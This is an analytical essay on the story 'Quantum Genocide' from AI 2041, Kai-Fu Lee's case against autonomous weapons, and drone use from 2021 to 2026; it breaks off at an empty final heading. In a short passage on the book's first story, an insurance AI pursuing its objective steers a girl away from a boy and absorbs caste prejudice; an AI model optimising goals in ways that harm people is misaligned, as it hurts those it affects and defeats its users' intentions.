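# "Quantum Genocide" in AI 2041: a story about autonomous weapons and their misuse

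## The 2021 book and what happens in the story

"Quantum Genocide" is a short story by the Chinese science fiction writer Chen Qiufan. Its villain is a scientist who makes a breakthrough in quantum computing and sends drones to kill the people he blames for climate change. The story is the seventh of ten in *AI 2041*, a book by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen published in September 2021. Lee, a computer scientist and investor, wrote an essay to follow each story. The essay after "Quantum Genocide" covers quantum computers, the security of bitcoin, and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

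Lee took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he developed an early speech recognition program. He later worked for Apple and Microsoft, ran Google's business in China and became head of the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. Chen was a colleague of his at Google before he turned to writing full time. The two had a joint experiment behind them already. In 2019, as Hernandez recounts in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, Chen won a literary prize with "State of Trance", a story he wrote together with an AI model that Lee had developed and that had learned to imitate Chen's prose. (One of the judges was also an AI.)

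For the book, Lee first drew up what he calls a technology map, an estimate of when each technology would mature and what might hold it back. Chen then invented characters, settings and plots to fit the map. Each chapter opens with a short note from Lee, continues with the story and ends with Lee's analysis. Chen wrote in Chinese, and four translators put the stories into English.

Lee asks readers to think of the stories as "scientific fiction", meaning that they rest on technologies he thinks have a better than 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041. Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity’s Many Possible AI Futures*, says Lee's list has more than 70 innovations.

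It is easy to read too much into that 80 percent. It applies to technologies one at a time, and a story usually needs several. If two technologies each have an 80 percent chance, and the chances are independent, both arrive only 64 percent of the time. The figure also leaves out everything human in a plot, such as whether the first person to get hold of a new machine happens to want revenge. "Quantum Genocide" strains the method in another way too. Lee writes in his introduction that he avoids predicting fundamental breakthroughs and mostly extrapolates from what exists, yet this plot turns on a breakthrough. (His essay does put a probability on a quantum computer of the necessary size.)

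The story is the longest in the book, at 47 pages in the 2024 paperback, and the essay adds 11 more. Lee says the first seven chapters run in order of increasing technical complexity, which would make this one, chapter 7, the most complex of them. He also lists an arms race in autonomous weapons among the themes of the last three chapters and chapter 6. Chapter 6 is about self-driving cars, so he probably meant chapter 7.

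### The plot

The outline that follows comes mostly from tianpan.co's *AI 2041*, a long blog post that retells the book chapter by chapter.

Robin leads a crew of hackers who work from a derelict fishing boat off Iceland, near Hrosshvalur, a data centre at Keflavík considered in the story to be the most secure on Earth. They want to steal the bitcoin of Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's unidentified inventor, whose early coins have sat almost untouched since the network's first years. Whoever holds the secret key to a coin can spend it, and the crew plans to use a quantum computer to get past that protection. During the attempt, they discover that someone is hacking them.

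The story then turns to its real antagonist, Marc Rousseau, a European physicist who is not part of Robin's crew. He has lost people he loved to disasters caused by climate change, and his grief has turned into rage at everyone who could have acted and did not. When he makes his own breakthrough in quantum computing, he uses it to break into supposedly secure systems and reach the Nakamoto fortune that Robin wanted.

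Rousseau has drawn up a "Doomsday Blacklist" of influential people he blames for the failure to act on climate change. Autonomous drones search for, identify and kill the people on the list in many parts of the world at the same time, and nobody approves the individual killings. In 2023, Lee described the chapter's scenario as a swarm, in which many drones coordinate with one another and carry on when some are lost.

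Besides the killings, Rousseau plans nuclear attacks, with the weapons disguised as space cargo, that would wreck the world's communications and might set off much wider destruction. Robin and another character, Xavier, race to prevent this. They find a way to limit the damage, and it leaves them with a choice that a post on tianpan.co describes as one between resetting the world's communication networks and saving countless lives. This wording is odd, because a reset sounds more like what saving the lives would require than an alternative to it. The post does not include the characters' decision.

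This retelling is probably right about the broad course of events, but the details of the ending are less certain. Lee and Chen confirm the drone swarm, and their table of contents confirms the quantum computers and the bitcoin. The publisher, Penguin, advertises a "rogue quantum computer scientist" whose revenge plot "imperils the world". Skagit Valley College Library's *Ai 2041* has another version of the same blurb, which adds that the scientist uses computer vision. The climate motive, the blacklist, the nuclear plan and the final choice come only from the blog post, which is imprecise in places. Its account of the book's opening story has a mother pressing her daughter to keep away from a boy, but omits the scene in which the mother sends her to meet him. It also includes under "Quantum Genocide" a remark about regulation lagging behind innovation that comes from Lee's 2023 foreword.

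Sources give different settings for the story because its two plot strands take place far apart. Penguin's blurb puts Rousseau's revenge plot in Munich, while Mal Warwick on Books, a review site, lists the chapter under Keflavík, where the hackers are. Reykjavik, the Icelandic capital, does not appear in any of these accounts. Keflavík is a separate town about fifty kilometres away by road.

### What does the killing: AI, the quantum computer or Rousseau?

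The plot combines two largely unrelated technologies, and it helps to ask what would remain of the story without one of them.

Without AI, Rousseau would still have money and free access to other people's computers. But to kill dozens of well-guarded people on several continents at once, he would have to recruit accomplices, any of whom might refuse, talk or fail. The drones replace these accomplices, using computer vision and coordinating with one another to find and recognise the targets.

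If the story instead had no quantum computer, the drones would be just as deadly, but Rousseau would lose his way into the locked systems and the fortune it brings him. A rich man or a government would need neither. tianpan.co also lists "enhanced targeting" among the things quantum computing would give such drones, but it doesn't name a mechanism. Codebreaking might well expose a victim's diary or whereabouts, but it doesn't help a camera tell one face from another.

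The nuclear plan is the part of the story that depends least on AI. It is an old-fashioned thriller device and, as summarized, doesn't require machine learning.

Rousseau himself compiles the list and decides that failure to act on the climate deserves death. In his introduction to the book, Chen traces the figure of the mad scientist who inflicts his creations on the world back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Rousseau only partly resembles Frankenstein, because his drones do as he wishes, while Frankenstein's creature acts on its own account and against its maker.

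### Misuse and misalignment

This difference matches the one AI safety researchers draw between misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a user intends and the system carries out as instructed. Misalignment is harm that results when a system pursues something its makers or users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses both categories and adds mistakes, in which a system causes harm without recognising it, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems when no single one is at fault.

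"Quantum Genocide" is a story about misuse. No drone turns on Rousseau or develops a goal of its own. The story fits the DeepMind scheme slightly awkwardly, since Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user acting against the developer's wishes, and the summaries of the story do not make clear who developed the drones. If Rousseau built them himself, he went against no developer's wishes, and a company's usage rules or refusal training would not have applied. The wider definition, which depends only on what the user wants, covers him either way.

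By contrast, the first story in the same book, "The Golden Elephant", describes something close to misalignment, in a domestic setting and without any deaths. A family in Mumbai signs up for an insurance scheme whose AI adjusts the premium to the family's behaviour. Soon the app is steering the teenage daughter away from a boy in her class. Her other classmates suspect that he comes from a Dalit family, the group at the bottom of India's old caste system. The AI's only goal was to keep insurance risk down, but according to tianpan.co it picked up caste prejudice from patterns in its data. Lee says in his note to that chapter that AI can "single-mindedly try to optimize certain goals" and cause harm as a side effect.

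A better objective or more careful training might fix the insurance app, but it would not stop Rousseau. Making his drones follow instructions more closely would, if anything, make them worse, because his instructions are the problem. Most of what could stop him is outside the drones: control over who can obtain such weapons, defences around the targets, detection, and the prospect of being caught. Drones built not to attack people would also help, but only if their owner could not remove that restriction.

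Some of the story's horror depends on the machines being autonomous, even though they follow orders. Nobody checks the target just before an attack, so a misidentification would kill the wrong person, which the DeepMind scheme would count as a mistake. The known outline of the plot contains no such case, and Rousseau wanted all the deaths in it.

### The word "genocide"

The title does not use "genocide" in its legal sense. The Genocide Convention, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948, covers killing and certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group as such, in whole or in part. The people on Rousseau's list share no nationality, ancestry or faith. He chose them because they had influence and did not use it to protect the climate. The convention's drafters considered protecting political groups but left them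 out, and it is doubtful that Rousseau's targets would have qualified even as a political group.

Killing leaders can form part of a genocide. In the Jelisić case of 1999, judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a killer may show intent to destroy a group by killing only a few of its members, if he chooses them for the effect their loss will have on the group's survival. By that reasoning, a campaign against one people's leaders could be genocide even with few deaths. Rousseau's campaign does not fit this description because he kills leaders from around the world to punish them and does not aim to destroy a particular people.

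The nuclear plan does not make the title accurate either. It could kill far more people than the drones, but the convention defines genocide by the intent to destroy a group and sets no minimum number of deaths, so indiscriminate mass killing is a different crime. The political scientists Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr use a closer term, politicide, for killing people because of their political position, although they had governments in mind as the killers. Chen's title makes most sense as a loose description of a man who sets out to exterminate a class of people, the powerful.

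### Reception

Penguin Random House, the book's American publisher, says the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and the *Financial Times* each named it a best book of the year. Critics have written very little about "Quantum Genocide" itself. Most of their comments on the collection are about its odd construction, half fiction and half lecture.

In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, a review for the science fiction magazine *Locus*, Wolfe says he generally distrusts stories published with "science fact" essays, but this book largely won him over. He found that the pairing showed what fiction is good for, because Lee writes about issues and the potential he sees in AI, while Chen writes about characters and uncovers the trouble in that potential. But some of Chen's pages read to him like more of Lee's commentary, and he thought Chen's storytelling instincts took over in "The Holy Driver",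 a story about remote driving, producing a car chase that needs no advanced technology. One could make a similar complaint about smuggled nuclear weapons in a book about AI.

Mal Warwick was harder on the fiction. He expected none of the ten stories to win a literary award and thought this was probably because the authors had devised them to prove a series of points. He preferred the essays. The criticism seems fair, since Lee mapped the technology before Chen created the characters. It also suggests some caution about using "Quantum Genocide" as evidence, because a plot built to show a danger will show it however unlikely the danger is. The only verdict on the story by name comes from an ordinary reader on the book-rating site The StoryGraph, who ranked it third of the ten for engagement but found the dialogue throughout the book an "absolute slog".

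Robbins, writing from Shenzhen for the magazine *The World of Chinese*, credited Lee with raising the danger of autonomous killing machines, along with privacy and inequality. But he wrote that powerful AI in the hands of corrupt and self-serving tyrants remains "unimaginable, or at least unspeakable" in the book. He does not mention "Quantum Genocide", but the story supports his criticism. It contains the most violent use of AI in the collection, yet the killer is a bereaved private individual and the victims are the powerful. A reader could conclude that drone swarms are chiefly a threat to governments, even though governments have far more money to buy them and more potential targets.

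Hernandez went further and called the whole book AI boosterism. He wrote that an AI in the book is never more corrupt than the people who made it. He meant this as a criticism, but it accurately describes Rousseau's drones.

Chen said he wanted the book to be hopeful. In *New sci-fi anthology 'AI 2041' presents hopeful realities of artificial intelligence*, an interview for Space.com, Spry quotes him on the "urgency to deliver a much more optimistic and plausible portrait of the future", with AI as a helper rather than a terminator. According to Parsons (2021), in *Twenty Years From Now*, Lee believes that too much negativity about AI could bring about the bad outcomes it predicts. "Quantum Genocide", a story of mass assassination, fits awkwardly with these aims.

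In an interview, Chen named misuse as one source of public fear of AI. With a villain like Rousseau, Lee and Chen can show a catastrophe and still maintain, as Lee does in his introduction, that AI is "inherently neither good nor evil". In his mid-2023 foreword to the paperback, Lee singled out this chapter and said that its swarm of autonomous drones was "not looking so far-fetched at all".

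## Kai-Fu Lee's 2021 case against autonomous weapons

Lee argues against autonomous weapons in the essay that follows "Quantum Genocide". *The Atlantic* published an adapted version on 11 September 2021. Much of the argument comes from a campaign that AI researchers had been running for six years.

The campaign's founding text is the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter's signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades", and repeated a description of them as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Because the weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, they wrote, every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market. They thought the weapons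 ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group. They asked for a ban on offensive weapons beyond "meaningful human control", but excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people choose their targets.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, helped to launch the letter. Russell (2022) explains a weapon's autonomy by comparing it to that of a chess program. Once the programmer presses "start", the program chooses the moves, often in positions nobody has seen before, and it needs no malice or self-awareness to do so.

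In 2017 Russell and a team of filmmakers made a short film called *Slaughterbots* with money from the institute. In one strand, an arms company's chief executive shows an audience tiny drones that find and kill chosen people. In the other, unidentified attackers use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador to the weapons talks in Geneva angrily told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

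The best-known critic of the film was Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. He called it "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS (2017)). In the passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he found four of the film's assumptions questionable at best: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments cannot keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. Russell and three colleagues replied in detail. In his response, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre observed that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible, and that their dispute was as much about politics and institutions as about engineering.

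Lee agrees with the film. He also quotes Russell's claim that physical limits on range, speed and payload will constrain autonomous weapons more than any weakness in their AI. Part of the reason is that mistakes are more acceptable in a weapon than in a self-driving car. Russell thinks a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough by military standards. Lee uses the claim to show how few obstacles there are to these weapons, but the physical limits still matter. Small drones cannot fly far, so someone has to get them close to their victims, which is a large part of the work for a man who wants to kill people on several continents at once.

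### The argument in *The Atlantic*

Lee published *The Third Revolution in Warfare* (2021) on the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks. He begins by asking what would happen if terrorists no longer had to die in their own attacks. He thinks the strongest objection to autonomous weapons is moral, since nearly all ethical and religious traditions demand a strong justification for taking a life, but most of the essay is about the weapons' consequences. Russell had also focused on consequences in Geneva, appealing to governments' self-interest because he doubted that morality would sway them.

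The first consequence is that killing becomes easier for the killer. Few people will give their lives for a cause, and with an autonomous weapon they don't have to.

Lee also worries about accountability. An army knows which soldier fired, but when a machine kills the wrong person, it is unclear who is responsible, and aggressors may escape blame for violating the laws of war. Russell reports the usual reply, that the law already covers people who launch an attack, through criminal intent if they meant the result and criminal negligence if they were careless. That seems right for deliberate murder, such as the deaths on Rousseau's list, where responsibility is clear. Lee's worry applies more strongly to mistakes, especially when the designer, commander and operator all acted reasonably.

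Lee reasons that a weapon able to recognise a person's face or gait can target any group as well as any individual, even to the point of genocide. He calls the story a "Unabomber-like scenario" in which a terrorist kills business elites and other prominent people. This confirms that the victims are selected members of an elite, though Lee leaves out the climate motive. Moving from individuals to groups is less straightforward than he suggests. An attacker needs a picture to target a known individual, but attacking a people requires some way to tell who belongs to it, and appearance is often a poor guide.

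The rest of Lee's argument concerns states. He fears that faster weapons will speed up wars and cause escalation, possibly to nuclear war, because an AI system trained for a narrow task cannot understand the wider consequences of what it does. He also expects an arms race, and quotes the 2015 letter's warning that one is "virtually inevitable", but omits the letter's condition that a major military power pushes ahead. The omission is somewhat understandable, since in spring 2022 Russell counted more than a dozen countries developing such weapons.

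Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right term. In Rodriguez's summary of her October 2025 interview with him, he says AI accounts for roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget and describes a competition over which armed forces can adopt the technology best. This weakens Lee's comparison with the Anglo-German naval race, which was enormously expensive. It weakens Lee's underlying point less, because fear of a rival can rush a government into adopting a weapon as well as paying for one.

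Lee grants that autonomous weapons have benefits. Fewer soldiers die if machines do the fighting. A responsible military could use them to attack only combatants and spare civilians, much as a car can brake for an inattentive driver. The weapons could also protect people against assassins.

Russell answers the first two arguments. He writes that wars end in practice when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction, so nations would no sooner let robots settle a war than play tiddlywinks to settle it. He adds that better aim would reduce civilian deaths only if armies used autonomous weapons about as often, and in the same kinds of places, as they now use piloted drones. More attacks by more parties could easily outweigh the gain in precision. The 2015 open letter had already warned that saving soldiers' lives is itself a danger, because a government that risks fewer of its own people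 may go to war more readily.

### Caracas, the Harpy and the $10 million swarm

To support his claim that autonomous weapons are close at hand, Lee writes that a drone like those in *Slaughterbots* "nearly killed the president of Venezuela in 2018" and that an experienced hobbyist could build one for less than $1,000.

The attack took place on 4 August 2018, while President Nicolás Maduro was speaking at a military parade in Caracas. Two drones carrying explosives blew up, injuring seven members of the National Guard. But people were piloting the drones remotely, and the 2015 letter expressly excludes remotely piloted drones. A man who said he had helped organise the attack later gave CNN (2019) videos of the group's practice flights. "Nearly killed" is also too strong, because neither drone came close enough to kill Maduro. The price is wrong too, since The Washington Times (2018) reported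 that the model named by Venezuela's interior minister sold for about $4,500.

The Caracas attack still gives Lee's argument some support, although it is not an example of a machine choosing whom to kill. It was the first known attempt to kill a head of state with shop-bought drones, and a small group got two of them into the area around a heavily guarded president. The organiser blamed the failure on equipment that blocked radio signals, which would probably be less effective against a drone without a remote pilot.

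The Israeli Harpy, an anti-radar weapon first tested in 1989, comes closer. People decide when to launch it and where to send it, and it then searches the area for radars, picks one and destroys it without human approval. Because it selects its own target, it is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. (Lee says "Fire and Forget" is the nickname of its warhead, but the phrase is a general term for weapons that need no guidance after launch.) But a working radar gives off a distinctive signal, and the Harpy cannot recognise a person. The manufacturer's later Harop, which can attack a wider range of targets, leaves the choice to a remote operator. The Harpy is evidence that armies have accepted autonomy for decades where the target is easy to distinguish, but a face in a crowd is much harder to identify.

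Lee also writes that a swarm of 10,000 drones "could wipe out half a city" and might in theory cost as little as $10 million, or $1,000 each. If each drone kills one person, as in the film, and none fail, 10,000 drones would kill 10,000 people, or half of a town of 20,000. Killing half the inhabitants of a city of a million would take 500,000 drones and, at Lee's price, $500 million. The figure may be partly based on the film, in which the salesman offers enough drones to kill half a city for $25 million.

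The sum also covers only the drones and leaves out testing, storage, transport, staff and the work of locating the victims. It assumes that the target has no defences, although Scharre pointed out in 2017 that the US government was already working on several kinds. At the price reported for the Caracas model, the same 10,000 drones would cost $45 million.

The sum is right about labour. Flying ten thousand drones at once would take thousands of pilots if the drones were not autonomous. Russell calls autonomous weapons scalable because an attacker can kill more people without recruiting more people to help. Rousseau has a stolen fortune, so he gains more from needing fewer recruits than from a low price.

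### Deterrence and the untraceable attack

Lee credits deterrence with keeping nuclear weapons in check, because a country that strikes first can expect to be destroyed in return. He writes that deterrence "does not apply" to autonomous weapons, "because a surprise first attack may be untraceable".

In one sentence, Lee goes from saying that an attack "may be untraceable" to saying that deterrence "does not apply". To go ahead, an attacker who fears retaliation has to believe he will never be identified, and a moderate chance of discovery can deter him if the punishment is severe. Investigators can also use evidence other than the weapon, such as purchases, journeys, messages and accomplices.

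Caracas is a fair test of attribution in practice, which made progress over several months but did not settle the dispute. *Venezuela President in Apparent Failed Drone Assassination Attempt* (Murison, 2018) reports that a group calling itself the National Movement of Soldiers in T-shirts claimed responsibility on social media within two days. Bellingcat's investigators concluded from public evidence that two drones had been used in an attack, but DroneDJ reported that they could not say who was behind it. Seven months later, the organiser spoke to CNN. By then American officials believed the attack was genuine, although one of their superiors had suggested the morning after it that Maduro's government might have faked it. Venezuela's opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, still suspected that it had.

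Meanwhile, Maduro had quickly blamed Colombia. The Colombian government denied any part in the attack, and the organiser later said it had played none, though his group had prepared on a farm in Colombia. This illustrates Lee's fear better than an attack that nobody ever solves. He says that attacks may be untraceable and that they can trigger a response very quickly. A government under pressure to act within hours, when reliable attribution takes months, may retaliate against the wrong country.

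Russell's account gives another reason to doubt deterrence, which applies even without secrecy. Nuclear war begins with an unmistakable event, but drone attacks can grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line. This makes it hard to say in advance which attack will bring retaliation, so attackers can more easily test the threat.

Lee's account of the nuclear case is also too simple. Fear of retaliation worked alongside other safeguards, and *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arms-control agreements between Washington and Moscow, verification, early-warning systems and export controls. If deterrence is weaker for autonomous weapons, some of these safeguards could still help, though export controls work less well on goods that anyone can buy in a shop.

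None of this would do much to restrain Rousseau. He wants revenge, and he might go ahead even if he knew the police would identify him the next day. The United States named the September 11 hijackers within days, but the prospect of being identified could not deter men who planned to die. Lee's comparison with the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, suggests the opposite, because Kaczynski hid. The FBI took some 17 years to find him, eventually with the help of his brother, who recognised his writing.

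The difference between the two kinds of attacker weakens Lee's argument. Autonomous weapons add little to what someone willing to die can already do, at least in a single attack. The people they newly tempt are those who would kill for a cause but want to survive, and because such people have something to lose, good detective work might deter them.

### Three remedies

Lee considers three ways to prevent disaster and finds fault with each. The first is to keep a human in the loop, which means a person must approve each decision to kill. Lee objects that much of these weapons' advantage comes from the speed and precision gained by leaving people out, so a country that wants to win will not give it up. He adds that the rule is hard to enforce and easy to evade, and that the protection it offers depends on the judgement and morals of the person in charge.

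Scharre's recent views support the objection about speed. He told 80,000 Hours, which produces Rodriguez's podcast, that the pace of war could eventually exceed what humans can manage, though this might take several decades. Definitions are also a problem. Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold*, which draws on a conversation with the defence entrepreneur John Dulin, argues that autonomy is a continuum, in which case "a human in the loop" can mean different amounts of control.

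Lee's remark about character is the important one for the story. A human in the loop guards against a machine's errors and against orders that a decent operator would refuse. But if that human is Rousseau, he approves every name, so the rule would slow him down and perhaps spare a bystander.

The second remedy is a ban. Lee's objection to it is political. He sees opposition from the United States, Britain and Russia as the main roadblock. He cites a letter "signed by 3,000 people", which appears to be the 2015 letter and understates its support. By January 2016, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people among the signers, and both numbers grew later.

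Lee is encouraged by the bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons, which he says appear to have been effective. However, the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against it, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention that prohibits them. Still, most armies don't have these weapons, which leaves fewer for anyone else to steal or buy.

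Russell describes a compromise that Lee does not discuss. In late 2019 a group of supporters and opponents of a ban met at the Boston home of the physicist Max Tegmark and considered prohibiting only small weapons aimed at people. They modelled the idea on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft but would give up the weapons best suited to mass assassination, which makes the proposal a good response to "Quantum Genocide" in particular. Russell thought the compromise was better than nothing, but he worried that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would constantly push against the size limit.

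Lee's third remedy is regulation, but he expects it to fail because it is hard to define autonomous weapons precisely without being too broad, and hard for inspectors to find violations. For the very long term, he imagines countries agreeing to fight only with robots, only in software, or with robots whose weapons cannot hurt people. Russell's point about tiddlywinks applies here too, since a country losing such a war would have every reason to break the agreement.

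### Lee's later remarks

On 7 October 2021, less than four weeks after the *Atlantic* article, Lee spoke at an online Computer History Museum event. According to Parsons, Lee now thought it was probably too late for a complete ban, or for a rule that only a human may trigger a weapon. He suggested hardware that detects harmful use, backed by legislation. He hoped the book would prompt experts to discuss global standards, but feared that the world might act only after a catastrophe.

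This position is more pessimistic than the one in the article, which treated a ban as difficult but still possible. The hardware idea is also hard to assess because he did not explain how it would work. A chip would have to distinguish a drone following a cyclist to film them from one starting an attack. A safeguard built into ordinary commercial drones might stop an impulsive or unskilled attacker, but it seems less likely to stop a physicist who can break into the world's most secure systems.

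Since then Lee seems to have said little about weapons, apart from his remark on the drone swarm in the 2023 foreword. His attention has moved to business. In August 2026 he launched a book about AI for chief executives, organisations and individuals. His remarks in Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) are about human strengths such as intuition and emotional connection.

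### A lone killer and a race between states

The story fits the first half of Lee's essay well. Rousseau kills without risking his life in the attack, picks his victims one by one, and cannot be deterred by ordinary means. The story supports the second half much less, because no rival powers race to match each other's weapons and no machine draws its owners into a war they did not want. Its nuclear danger comes from one man's plan, not from the escalation Lee describes.

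The book's publicity also tended to emphasize states. The Belfer Center held a seminar with Lee at Harvard on 4 October 2021, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, as part of its Avoiding Great Power War Project, although great power war is an odd subject to pair with a thriller about a grieving physicist.

According to the 2015 letter, states race to develop the weapons, mass production makes them cheap, and some reach private hands. Lee leaves this connection mostly implicit. If Rousseau got his drones that way, his murders are a consequence of the arms race, and a treaty between governments might have prevented them. But if he built them himself from parts and software that anyone can obtain, the people on his list would have died even if every government had complied with such a treaty.

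## Drones, assassination and the law from 2021 to 2026

In March 2021, six months before *AI 2041* came out, the United Nations panel that monitors the arms embargo on Libya described what may have been the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. Its report covers fighting in 2020, when the Tripoli government, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating convoys. It listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, among the weapons, and said such systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

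In late May, newspapers reported the passage as an account of the first killing by a robot. The panel had described what the Kargu-2 could do, but had not stated that anyone used its autonomous mode in Libya or that the drone killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone attacks only when an operator gives the order. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* helped to spread the story, thought autonomous use was quite possible but did not conclude that it had happened.

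Nobody has since established whether a machine chose its own target in this war. Wreckage probably could not show it, because the same drone can attack with or without a pilot's approval, depending on its software. Lee had said that autonomous weapons were close at hand, and by 2021 an army could evidently buy something very like one. He had also said that inspectors would find violations hard to detect, and the UN investigators looking into this war could not say whether a machine had chosen its target.

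### What drones in Ukraine do by themselves

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has produced far more evidence. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that tens of thousands of drones were in use on the front lines, but people controlled most of them remotely and the drones were not really cooperating.

Drones used in the war have been automated one task at a time. Long-range drones have followed preset routes from the start, and some can now find their way when jamming blocks satellite signals. With many short-range drones, the pilot can pick out a vehicle through the camera and the drone will steer itself over the last few hundred metres, even if the radio link fails. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target.

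Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had found and attacked Russian equipment without human help, on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian model, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Both statements come from interested parties. Activists who want a ban have every reason to stress how far autonomous weapons have advanced. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they told the Associated Press in November 2026 that independent attacks had happened only in select instances.

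Lee expected the need for speed to remove people from control of weapons. In Ukraine the pressure to do so has come mostly from jamming. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington put the success rate of manually flown drones at 10 to 20 percent, and thought that autonomous guidance could raise it to 70 or 80 percent. These are field estimates, not controlled comparisons, but even half that gain would give an army a strong reason to adopt autonomous guidance. Both sides also get around jamming by controlling drones through long optical fibres, which can't be jammed and keep the pilot in control.

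The drones have become very cheap. In 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones for some $2.6 billion, a little under $600 each. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said drones had made nearly 820,000 video-confirmed hits in 2025. If Ukraine bought about as many as planned, it got roughly one confirmed hit for every five or six drones, which fits the failure rate Watling and Reynolds describe.

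These figures allow a better check on Lee's swarm of 10,000 drones for $10 million. He set the price too high, since at Ukrainian prices the same swarm would cost under $6 million. But at Ukrainian failure rates only 2,000 to 4,000 would arrive, and not every arrival kills. (An unprepared city has far less jamming than a front line, so the failure rate there would be lower.)

Drones have begun to cooperate on a small scale. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred operations, usually with three drones at a time. People chose the targets and authorised the attacks, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. Scharre thinks large swarms are several decades away from transforming warfare. He worries that there could then be a "flash war", in which machines on both sides react to one another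 too fast for anyone to stop the escalation. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too violently, but he points out that nobody can pause a war in the same way. Lee has a similar fear of escalation. The war in Ukraine has not tested it, because people there still control the pace of the fighting.

Defences have also improved. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 810 long-range drones and decoys, and Ukraine's air force reported stopping all but about 60 with gunfire, missiles, jamming and cheap interceptor drones. Scharre was right in 2017 to question the assumption that no defence works. However, Ukraine built this system over years of nightly attacks, and few politicians or business leaders elsewhere have comparable protection.

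### Attacks on leaders and by armed groups

Since 2021 drones have repeatedly been the weapon in attacks on individual leaders, or in what looked like such attacks.

| Date | Intended target | What happened | Who or what guided the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Mustafa al-Kadhimi, prime minister of Iraq | Small drones carried explosives to his Baghdad home. He survived. | Unclear; no evidence that the drones chose a target |
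| July 2022 | Ayman al-Zawahiri, leader of al-Qaeda | A US drone killed him on a balcony in Kabul. | A remote crew |
| May 2023 | Vladimir Putin, according to Russia | Two drones exploded over the Kremlin. Putin was elsewhere, and Ukraine denied responsibility. | Unclear; a building is a fixed target |
| October 2024 | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel | A drone from Lebanon hit his house in Caesarea while he was away. | Probably a preset route to a fixed target |
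| September 2025 | A gang leader in Port-au-Prince, Haiti | Government drones hit a birthday gathering and killed at least eight children. | Pilots |

Armed groups have used drones to kill larger numbers of people. In October 2023 drones killed scores of people at a military academy graduation in Homs, Syria. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iraqi militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. In August 2025 an attack in Colombia brought down a police helicopter and killed 13 officers, and officials blamed a drone flown by a rebel group. Mexican drug cartels use piloted drones to drop explosives on rivals and villages. A drone can reach a fixed target, such as the academy or the base in Jordan, on a preset route, and there is no sign that software selected the victims in any of these attacks.

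There appears to be no confirmed case of an autonomous hunt for particular people like the one in "Quantum Genocide". The most similar system in public reporting is Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army used this software to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers approved the names, sometimes after about 20 seconds, and aircrews carried out the attacks. The army denied that the software's output was a list of confirmed targets. Rousseau, by contrast, draws up his own list and leaves the attacks to machines. The reports about Lavender are more relevant to Lee's doubts about keeping a human in the loop, because 20 seconds is hardly enough time to check a name.

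Drone attacks can also be hard to attribute. Nobody claimed the attacks on al-Kadhimi or the academy in Homs. Suspicion in the Iraqi case fell on militias backed by Iran, but no public trial followed. In December 2025 Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones against one of Putin's residences. Ukraine denied it, and American intelligence officials reportedly concluded that Ukraine had not targeted the residence. Drones also make it easier for a government that wants a pretext to make a false accusation, because outsiders have little means of checking whether an attack took place. Lee did not discuss this risk.

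### Could one man do it?

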